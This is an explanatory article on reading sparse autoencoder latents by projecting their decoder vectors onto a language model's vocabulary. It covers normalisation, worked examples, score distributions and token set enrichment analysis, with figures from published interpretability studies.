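# Projecting a sparse autoencoder latent's decoder vector onto the vocabulary

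## What is a dictionary latent, and how can it be read as a list of tokens?

A language model turns text into vectors called activations, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild those activations from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary. Each element is called a latent, or in many papers a feature, and contributes to the activations along one fixed direction, its decoder vector. Multiplying the decoder vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words gives one number per word. The words with the highest and lowest numbers give a first idea of how the latent affects the model's output.

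This is the vocabulary projection, which *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) describes as the default way of interpreting SAE latents in terms of the vocabulary. It takes almost no compute, since it needs no text and no run of the model. But it accounts for only one of the routes by which a latent can affect the output, and for many latents, especially in early layers, it returns a jumble of word fragments.

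### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A leading space counts as part of a token, so " concept" and "concept" are different tokens.

At every position in the text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by e, about 2.7.

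Between the input tokens and the logits, the model keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. Its starting value comes from the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary token. A series of blocks then updates it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP blocks (or feed-forward layers) process each position separately. Each block computes an output f(x) from the current vector x and adds it to x, so x becomes x + f(x). The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks.

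The unembedding matrix turns this final vector into logits. It has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Most models normalise the vector just before this step. Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to embed the input tokens.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

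The individual entries of a model's activations seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. This can work as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. Researchers use SAEs to search for these directions.

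It has two layers. The encoder computes how strongly each latent activates on a vector x. For latent i, with encoder vector eᵢ,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where b and cᵢ are learned constants and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The latent stays off unless x points far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the decoder vectors dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

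Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it also penalises the total activation of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer it is trained on. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers fit SAEs to the residual stream, to the activations inside MLP blocks and to the outputs of attention blocks.

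The SAE is separate from the model, which runs the same way without it. A latent "writes" its decoder vector in the sense that the model's activations contain, to a good approximation, the term fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Because eᵢ and dᵢ are separate vectors, a latent has an input side and an output side. The encoder vector determines which texts activate the latent, and researchers usually study it through activating examples, which are texts that activate the latent strongly. The decoder vector determines what the latent changes. Lee and colleagues compare the encoder vector to the key in a memory and the decoder vector to the value. The two vectors need not resemble each other. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a latent in the model Pythia that activated on assorted function words and punctuation marks. A language model could not work out an explanation from these activations,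 but the top tokens in the latent's vocabulary projection were " her", " she", " herself" and other forms of the same pronoun.

An SAE is trained on activations alone, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that don't affect the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues therefore used a latent's effects on the output to check whether the latent has a role in the network.

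### From a decoder vector to a list of tokens

Write U for the unembedding matrix and d for a latent's decoder vector. The vocabulary projection is the product

s = U d

The product Ud has one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for token t is the dot product of row t of U with the decoder vector d. A token scores high if its row points in much the same direction as d, and below zero if its row points the opposite way. In the smallest GPT-2, this takes 50,257 dot products of 768-entry vectors. The highest-scoring tokens are the latent's promoted tokens, and the lowest-scoring are its suppressed tokens.

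Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the insides of language models, lists both for hundreds of thousands of GPT-2 latents. One of them, in layer 5 of the smallest GPT-2, is labeled "the word 'concept' and related terms" and is active on about 0.016% of tokens. The top and bottom of its list are as follows.

| Promoted token | Score | Suppressed token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ually" | 1.65 | "cffff" | −0.73 |
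| "ual" | 1.15 | "ieri" | −0.67 |
| " concept" | 0.88 | "deen" | −0.66 |
| "uality" | 0.88 | "istle" | −0.65 |
| "matically" | 0.84 | "hiro" | −0.62 |

The highest-scoring tokens include "ually" and "ual", which follow "concept" to complete "conceptually" and "conceptual". The token " concept" also scores high, though the word seldom follows itself. This may be because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, using the same matrix for input and output. If the decoder vector still resembles the embedding of the input word, that matrix will give the word a high score as an output. Neither explanation fits "matically". The suppressed tokens have no visible theme, which is common. Bloom and Lin (2024) remark in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a statistical study of such lists, that a latent's promoted and suppressed tokens are rarely both interpretable.

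### Direct, indirect and total effects

When a latent in the residual stream has activation f, it contributes f d to the stream, where d is its decoder vector. Later blocks only add further terms to the stream, so this contribution reaches the unembedding U unchanged and, apart from normalisation, adds f U d to the logits. This is the latent's direct effect, and the vocabulary projection U d is the direct effect for one unit of activation.

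Later blocks also take the residual stream as input, so adding f d to it may change which positions an attention block draws on and which neurons an MLP block activates. The indirect effect is the change in the logits caused by the resulting changes in these blocks' outputs. Attention can spread this effect to later positions, so a latent may matter for tokens beyond the next one. The total effect is the direct and indirect effects together.

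Measuring the total effect requires an experiment on the running model. Ablation sets the latent to zero. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model up to the layer of interest, split the activations into latents, subtracted one latent's contribution and then ran the rest of the model. If a token became less likely, the latent had been helping to predict it. Steering raises the latent's activation instead. Bricken's team held a latent for Arabic script at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the result agreed with their reading of the latent.

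The indirect effect can work against the direct one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate, and that late MLP layers tended to suppress the most likely token. If the same happens to a single latent's contribution, a token can rank at the top of the latent's projection and still gain little in the actual output.

### From the logit lens to latent dashboards

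The method was first applied to whole residual-stream vectors. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) took the vector at each intermediate layer of GPT-2 and applied the model's output step to it, as though the model ended there, and called this the logit lens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave plausible guesses of the right part of speech, and by the middle layers the model's eventual answer usually ranked near the top. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave the continuation "oreceptor" at first and the correct "oregressive" only in later layers. The logit lens is still used on current models. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), applying it to Qwen3.5-2B on the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" gives "bug" a score 20.37 higher than "insect".

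Such results are not guaranteed. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would then return gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each block adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Projecting a latent onto the vocabulary also assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means roughly what it would mean at the end. nostalgebraist also warned that activations probably hold information that no list of tokens can show.

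Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, moved from studying whole vectors to studying their parts. They treated the residual stream as a channel that successive layers update, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed "value vectors", one for each neuron, with the neuron's activation as the weight. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix gives every token a score that does not depend on the text. The neuron's activation does depend on the text, and it multiplies all of these scores by the same amount.

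To test whether the resulting lists mean anything, they sampled ten value vectors from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In GPT-2, the annotators assigned 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The scores for random vectors show that people find some patterns in noise, but the models' own vectors scored much higher.

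Splitting the block into parts was necessary. When the annotators read the projection of a whole MLP output, the share, excluding concepts made up of stopwords and punctuation, fell to 11.8% in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the Wikipedia model. The team also tested the lists by intervening. Increasing the weight of only ten value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, which would be hard to explain if the lists were unrelated to what the vectors do.

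An SAE has nearly the same structure as an MLP block, with the decoder vector in place of the value vector, so the projection used for value vectors extends easily to SAE latents. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues computed this projection for the latents of a one-layer model, where no later block can add an indirect effect, and called the results logit weights. In March 2024, Bloom and Lin applied the projection to latents from the residual stream of GPT-2, which has many layers. They noted that anyone who interprets such scores in a multi-layer model is using the logit lens, whether or not they mention it. A few months later, EleutherAI used the same projection as extra material for language models that write explanations of latents.

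By then the scores were already standard on the pages where researchers look up latents. Anthropic had published an interactive dashboard for each latent in its 2023 study, showing activating examples next to the effects on the logits. Callum McDougall reproduced the design in SAE Vis, an open-source tool, and Neuronpedia built its own dashboards on SAE Vis. Neuronpedia had more than 600,000 dashboards at launch, according to its post *Announcing Neuronpedia*. As of 2026, it lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors, including those from SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

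Most visitors first see a latent's short label, which is at the top of its page and was usually written by a language model. Neuronpedia's guide to its dashboards, *SAE Features*, describes labels that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote from the texts that activate the latent most. At least one of the site's newer labelling programs also gives the language model the ten highest-scoring tokens, according to Neuronpedia's description of its settings. If that program wrote the label, a match between the label and those tokens does not independently confirm either.

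## How is the projection computed, and what do its scores mean?

The formula s = U d assumes that the decoder vector d is already in the coordinates of the residual stream, and it omits the normalisation that most models apply just before the unembedding. A full calculation has four steps.

1. If the decoder vector belongs to a space inside an MLP or attention block, multiply it by that block's output matrix.
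2. Multiply each entry by the final norm's gain, a list of learned constants.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

### Bringing the decoder vector into the residual stream

A decoder vector has as many entries as the activations its SAE reconstructs. If the SAE was trained on the residual stream, the vector needs no conversion before projection. The same is true if the SAE was trained on an MLP block's output, because the model adds that output directly to the residual stream. It is also true for a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

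Other SAEs, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, reconstruct the activations of the neurons inside an MLP block. Their decoder vectors have one entry per neuron, which is 3,072 entries in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 768 in the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix turns neuron activations into the block's output, so multiplying the decoder vector by this matrix gives the vector that the latent adds to the stream. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons' value vectors, which Geva and colleagues projected one at a time.

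Decoder vectors from SAEs trained on attention blocks can need a similar conversion. Each block contains several heads, which gather information from earlier positions in parallel, and an output matrix that combines their results. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the joined outputs of the heads, before the output matrix. A decoder vector from such an SAE must pass through that matrix before it is projected onto the vocabulary. This step is easy to miss in the smallest GPT-2, where 12 heads with 64 entries each make 768 entries, the same as the width of the residual stream. A program that skips the output matrix will therefore run without an error and print a meaningless list of tokens.

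It therefore helps to check which part of the model an SAE was trained on before reading its projections. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so its latents do not all need the same conversion. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each attention block before adding it to the stream, so an attention latent has to go through that norm as well.

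### The final norm

Many recent models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / r(x)

Here r(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x (the square root of the average of their squares), g is the gain, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the final residual vector x is the sum of one latent's contribution, f d, and everything else. The latent's term in the logits is then

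(f / r(x)) · U(g ⊙ d)

The gain is the same for every text, so the projection should include it: s = U(g ⊙ d). Some libraries multiply the gain into U when they load a model, in which case U d is already correct.

The norm's scale, r(x), is different. It depends on the whole residual vector, including what every other latent and block has written there, so the weights alone cannot supply it. At a given position in a text, it divides every latent's contribution by the same number. At another position the number may be larger or smaller. (A latent also changes r(x) slightly by being active, an effect that the projection leaves out.)

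Published versions of the formula treat the norm differently. EleutherAI multiplied the decoder vector by the unembedding without a separate norm. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) applied the final norm to the decoder vector by itself, as if it were the whole residual vector. Liu and Deng (2026) did the same in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, where they work out what latents do mainly from a model's weights.

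Under RMSNorm, normalising the decoder vector alone divides by r(d) instead of r(x). This multiplies all of the latent's scores by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, a decoder vector of length 1 has a root mean square of 1/48, so normalising it makes every score 48 times larger. The same latent and token may therefore score 0.1 in one tool and 4.8 in another.

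The size of the scores affects any statistic computed from their softmax. Liu and Deng applied a softmax to each latent's top 100 scores and computed the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the tokens. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they noted that the entropies clustered near the maximum unless they normalised first. Small differences between scores give nearly equal probabilities, whatever the tokens are.

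GPT-2 uses an older design, LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by the gain and then adds a learned bias vector β. Applying all of this to a decoder vector with mean entry m gives the scores

U(g ⊙ (d − m)) / σ(d) + Uβ

The last term does not contain d, so it adds the same token scores to every latent in the dictionary. Tokens with high scores in this term can therefore move up the lists of many unrelated latents. When the model runs, it adds Uβ once regardless of which latents are active, so Uβ is not part of any latent's effect. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain, but leaving out the bias, fixes this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues included GPT-2 in their study, and their formula, taken literally, includes the bias for that model.

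Liu and Deng acknowledge that normalising a decoder vector in isolation is an approximation, and they tested whether it distorts their rankings of latents by attention score, which measures how strongly latents would interact in the next layer's heads. They ranked the latents with and without normalisation for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, and the average rank correlation in each layer was between about 0.88 and 0.99. This suggests that normalisation changes their attention rankings little, but the test did not cover token scores, and neither ranking used the scale r(x) from an actual run. Under RMSNorm, normalisation does not change the order of a single latent's token list as long as both versions include the gain, because it divides every token's score by the same positive number.

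### A worked example

For example, a model could have a three-entry residual stream, a four-token vocabulary and a gain of 1 for every entry, and a latent could have the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | (2, 0, 0) | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "bank" | (1, 1, 0) | 0.8 + 0.6 | 1.4 |
| "money" | (−1, 2, 0) | −0.8 + 2 × 0.6 | 0.4 |
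| "the" | (0, 0, 3) | 3 × 0 | 0 |

The top token is "river", although the row for "bank" is better aligned with the latent's decoder vector (cosine similarity 0.99, versus 0.8 for "river"). The row for "river" is longer, and a dot product grows with length as well as alignment. A token with an unusually long row can therefore score high for many latents.

The example also shows why the calculation has to include the gain. If the gain were (1, 3, 1), the decoder vector would become (0.8, 1.8, 0) before the unembedding, and the scores would be 1.6 for "river", 2.6 for "bank" and 2.8 for "money", which would reverse the order of the three tokens.

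With the original gain, "river" scores 1.2 more than "money". If the latent has activation f and the final norm's scale is r, its direct effect multiplies the odds of "river" over "money" by

e^(1.2 f / r)

At activation 2 and scale 1, the factor is e^2.4, or about 11. Doubling the activation to 4 raises it to e^4.8, or about 122. If the norm's scale also doubles to 2, the factor falls back to about 11. The token list is the same in all three cases, although the strength of the effect changes.

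The interpretability researcher Bart Bussmann drew attention to this exponential growth after working with an SAE on a model's final layer. Doubling a latent's activation doubles its effect on the logits but squares the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Bussmann suggested that this may partly explain why a latent's weaker activations are often harder to interpret than its strongest ones, since their direct influence on the next token is much smaller. The argument applies mainly to latents near the end of the model, where less of the effect passes through later blocks.

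Scores from different latents are not directly comparable either. Doubling a latent's decoder vector and halving its activations would double its scores without changing the SAE's reconstruction. Many SAEs prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1, but the latents still differ in how strongly they activate. A latent with a top score of 0.5 and a typical activation of 40 contributes more to its top token than one with a top score of 2 and a typical activation of 5.

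Liu and Deng ablated latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group, each on the text that activated it most. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Relative to a token whose logit stays the same, the top token's odds changed by factors of about 2.3 and 1,250. For comparison, they also ablated latents that were active at the same position and had decoder vectors of nearly the same length, but whose top tokens had no common theme. This changed the same token's logit by a median of less than 0.05. All of these figures are total effects, which include the responses of later layers.

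### Why only differences between scores matter

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, and dividing by their sum cancels that factor. So a latent that scored 5 for every token would have no direct effect on the prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

A small increase in a latent's activation raises a token's probability if the token's score is above the vocabulary's average score, weighted by each token's current probability, and lowers it if the score is below that average. A token that the latent suppresses may therefore well have a positive score.

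If the four tokens in the example start with a probability of 25% each, the average score is 0.85. The score for "money" is 0.4, and at activation 2 and scale 1 its probability drops from 25% to 5%. If the text instead makes "the" almost certain, at 97%, with 1% for each of the others, the average is 0.034, because "the" has a score of 0 and nearly all the probability. At activation 2, the latent now raises "money" from 1% to 1.6%. At activation 4, it lowers "money" from 1% to 0.5%, because "river" and "bank" then have most of the probability, which raises the average.

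None of this affects the order of the scores. On any text, the latent's direct effect multiplies the probability of a higher-scoring token by a larger factor than that of a lower-scoring one. The scores alone don't determine which tokens gain probability and which lose it, because that also depends on what the model was about to predict. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary gives each list a consistent zero, but that average counts very rare tokens as much as common ones.

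The same property applies to attention scores, because attention also uses a softmax. Liu and Deng found that the average scores between latents in Llama 3.1 8B were negative in almost every layer. They point out that only the relative differences between scores affect where attention goes, so negative averages don't by themselves indicate a problem.

Automated descriptions of latents can easily lose the sign of a score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens for each latent and asked for a description. For simplicity, they did not distinguish between concepts the latent promotes and concepts it suppresses. Such a description can name the right subject but get the direction of the effect wrong.

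Gemma 2 differs slightly from this account because it caps its final logits. It replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z / 30), which keeps every value between −30 and 30. The cap hardly changes logits near zero, but it shrinks larger ones and dampens any further change to them. When a token's capped logit is 15, a small push from a latent has only 75% of its usual effect, and at 20 it has about 56%. Adding a constant to every logit before the cap can also change the token probabilities, because the cap compresses some logits more than others. The cap preserves the order of the logits, so applying it to a projection would not change the token list, but the odds calculated from the scores become approximate.

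### Which vector and which matrix?

An SAE latent has two vectors, and a model has two matrices with one row per token, so there are four possible projections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them in an appendix. For each projection, they gave the resulting tokens to a language model, which wrote a description of the latent. Another language model wrote five sentences that, according to the description, should activate the latent, and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five.

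The first comparison used 52 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 64 from Llama 3.1 8B and 24 from the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed.

| Vector and matrix | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Encoder, unembedding | 38% | 14% | 25% |
| Decoder, embedding | 52% | 20% | 25% |
| Encoder, embedding | 29% | 16% | 21% |

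The decoder vector scored higher than the encoder vector with either matrix in all three models, but the samples were small and the margins of error wide. For Gemma, the interval for the standard projection ran from 31% to 58%. A second comparison used only the decoder vector, with 260, 320 and 120 latents. This time the unembedding scored higher in all three models, by 41% to 37% for Gemma, 14% to 12% for Llama and 20% to 13% for GPT-2, but the intervals still overlapped in each model.

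The second result is hard to interpret because Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, so any difference between the two variants in those models must come from the norm, another processing step, or random variation in the written descriptions. Only Llama 3.1 8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its gap was two percentage points.

Both comparisons also measured how well a description predicts the texts that activate the latent. They did not test which variant best predicts the latent's effect on the output. The case for multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding is that the product gives the latent's direct effect.

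Liu and Deng also kept the pairing of the encoder vector with the embedding matrix, as a way to find the input tokens that activate a latent. A token whose embedding points along the encoder vector will tend to activate the latent, at least in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the embedding. How much this adds to the decoder projection depends on how similar the SAE's encoder and decoder vectors are. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs they examined, the cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors averaged about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs it was much lower throughout, so the two vectors can give quite different lists of tokens.

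### What the projection costs

For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, the projection takes about 256,000 dot products of 2,304-entry vectors, or some 590 million multiplications. Finding activating examples means running the model over a large collection of text. That run takes the same amount of computation whether a researcher wants examples for one latent or for every latent in the layer, so the projection saves the most computation when the researcher is studying only a few latents.

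Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the compute needed to cover every MLP neuron in a model. They assumed that the activating examples would come from 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, the sample that Neuronpedia uses.

| Model | Operations for activating examples | Operations for projections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 140 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 140 |
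| Gemma 2 27B | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 250 |

These ratios are probably about three times too high. The estimate for activating examples assumes six operations per model parameter for each token, the usual figure for training. Running a model takes only about two, because there is no backward pass to compute weight updates. With that correction, activating examples take roughly 45 to 85 times as much compute as the projection. The gap widens with the amount of text, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues put it at seven to eight orders of magnitude for a collection the size of the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes. They expect SAE latents to take about ten times as much compute as neurons under either method.

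The smaller sample takes little compute, since the corrected figure for Gemma 2 2B amounts to a few minutes on one data-centre GPU. Both methods cost extra if the results are to be turned into descriptions, because a person or a language model has to read them. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI calculated that explaining a million latents from their activating examples would cost about $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The projection doesn't require finding a suitable text first, so it can be computed even for a latent that stays inactive throughout the collection.

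## What patterns appear in the token scores, and how are they told from noise?

The ten highest-scoring tokens make up 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary. They are a fair summary of latents that raise a few tokens a lot, but they can look random for latents that shift tens of thousands of tokens slightly. A histogram of all the scores separates these cases, and three statistics describe its shape.

### The shape of the distribution

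The standard deviation σ measures how far the scores s typically lie from their mean μ. Skewness and kurtosis are averages over the whole vocabulary:

skewness = average of ((s − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − μ) / σ)⁴

Skewness is positive when the most extreme scores lie mainly above the mean, and negative when they lie mainly below it. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens score very far from the mean in either direction. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract 3 and report the "excess" kurtosis.

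For example, take a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a latent that scores one token at 1 and the rest at 0. The standard deviation is about 0.1, the skewness 9.8 and the kurtosis 98. A latent that scores half the tokens at 0.1 and the other half at −0.1 has about the same standard deviation, but its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the standard deviation but not the skewness or kurtosis. A cutoff on the standard deviation therefore applies only to scores computed in the same way.

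### From neurons to latents

Researchers first sorted neurons this way. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that 1–5% of neurons activated on the same inputs in each. They then multiplied the neurons' output vectors by the unembedding and found that almost all of the universal neurons in later layers fell into three classes.

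- Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others alone, which gives high kurtosis and positive skewness. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set, which gives high kurtosis and negative skewness. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, which gives a high variance. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

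In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models, which were tested to rule out GPT-2's tied embeddings as the cause.

Suppression neurons activated far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens, and the researchers hypothesize that the neurons' separate, imperfect estimates combine into a more reliable one. A token at the bottom of a component's list may therefore be a likely next token when that component is active.

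A small standard deviation in the token scores doesn't show that a component is unimportant either. One last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model, yet its weights were among the largest. Raising its activation greatly increased the scale of the final norm. This shrank the differences between logits and made the model less certain, but changed the order of the tokens little.

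Bloom and Lin extended the approach to SAE latents in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, using the residual stream at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. For most latents, the token scores were roughly normally distributed with some outliers, which were often related tokens. Bloom and Lin plotted skewness against kurtosis to identify four less typical kinds of distribution.

| Kind of latent | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Typical effect |
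|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.03 to 0.07 | High | Not specified | Promotes a set such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
| Suppression | Not specified | Negative | Low | Suppresses a set of tokens |
| Partition | High | Positive | Low | Splits the vocabulary by leading spaces and capital letters |
| Local context | Low | High | High | Promotes a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |

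The names come from the neuron study, but the definitions differ. Gurnee's suppression neurons have high kurtosis, whereas Bloom and Lin's suppression latents have low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin acknowledge that these latents may be partition latents that are active in more specific contexts. They gave no exact thresholds and did not count how many latents belong to each kind.

Any such count depends heavily on the cutoffs chosen. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then chose an excess kurtosis threshold of 231 to keep the prediction and suppression neurons separate from them.

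Latent 4467 shows why the whole distribution matters. Its role was not obvious from its Neuronpedia dashboard, but when Bloom and Lin split the histogram by whether a token starts with a space, they saw that the latent promotes tokens without a leading space. In GPT-2, 33,135 tokens, or about 66% of the vocabulary, start with a space, so a latent like this shifts the scores of thousands of tokens with no meaning in common.

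### Token set enrichment

Splitting a histogram works only if someone guesses the right property. To test many guesses at once, Bloom and Lin adapted a method that biologists use to check whether a known set of genes is unusually active in a sample such as diseased tissue. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, has four steps.

1. Choose sets of tokens in advance, such as all tokens made up of digits.
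2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the latent's scores.
3. Go down the ranking with a running total that rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. In the simplest version, a hit adds 1 divided by the size of the set, and a miss subtracts 1 divided by the number of tokens outside it.
4. Take the total's furthest point from zero as the enrichment score. A high peak means that the latent promotes the set, and a deep trough means that it suppresses it.

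For example, a set of three tokens could be at ranks 1, 2 and 4 in a list of ten. Each token in the set adds 1/3, and each token outside it subtracts 1/7.

| Rank | In the set? | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1/3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Yes | +1/3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | No | −1/7 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Yes | +1/3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | No | −1/7 | 0.71 |

The total then falls by 1/7 at each rank and reaches zero at rank 10, so the enrichment score is its peak of about 0.86. Three tokens can occupy three of the ten ranks in 120 ways, and four of these give a peak at least as high. A random order would therefore give a score at least this high about 3% of the time.

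Bloom and Lin applied the method to the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness. Their sets included tokens with certain kinds of characters, verb forms identified by an automatic tagger, and the 300 most common American boys' and girls' names.

In the verb tests, latent 5382 scored highest, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The tagger had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String" in that set, and the latent did not promote them.

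Latent 89 had a high score for tokens in capitals, and the full histogram showed that it raises the scores of many kinds of all-capitals tokens. The top tokens on its dashboard had suggested a narrower pattern of a leading space and two capital letters.

Latent 2896 scored high for boys' names but not for girls' names, yet it didn't seem to be a name latent. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", and its ten most suppressed tokens were strongly associated with women. From its activating examples and some test prompts, Bloom and Lin concluded that it often responds to punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". The high enrichment score reflected a real link with gender, but "boys' names" was the wrong description. Latent 2896 is also their only plausible example of a latent whose most promoted and most suppressed tokens both form meaningful groups, and its skewness would not have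 identified it as a suppression latent.

Latent 18206 was the opposite case. It scored highly for girls' names, but the set was too small and left out promoted tokens such as " Nicole" and " Louise", which are female names outside the 300 most common. The latent is especially active on the second part of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". Bloom and Lin were unsure how to interpret this, because GPT-2 has tied embeddings.

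The method can only find themes that someone has included as a set, and overlapping sets can give misleading results. For example, latent 18006 scored high for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Many English verbs use the same form for both, so the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the latent favours one over the other. Selecting latents by high skewness also leaves out those with negative skewness, which are the most likely to suppress a set.

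Bloom and Lin looked for outliers and inspected them by hand, without significance tests or a correction for the number of comparisons. Testing 5,000 latents against the five character-based sets makes 25,000 comparisons, and about 750 of them would pass a 3% cutoff by chance. Bloom and Lin recommend estimating the false discovery rate before using the method on a large scale.

Shuffling the tokens is a simple way to simulate the enrichment scores that would arise by chance, but it assumes that the tokens' scores are independent. Related tokens tend to have similar rows in the unembedding, so a vector that happens to raise " walking" will probably raise " running" as well. Shuffling would therefore make many enrichment scores look more significant than they are.

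### Why a plausible list can mislead

Some tokens appear near the top of many unrelated lists. One cause is a long row in the unembedding, as with "river" in the earlier worked example. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to frequent words, which often have long rows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports the opposite, that rows are longer for tokens the model is less likely to generate. The recurring tokens may therefore differ between models, but counting how often each token appears in the top ten across a dictionary will identify them.

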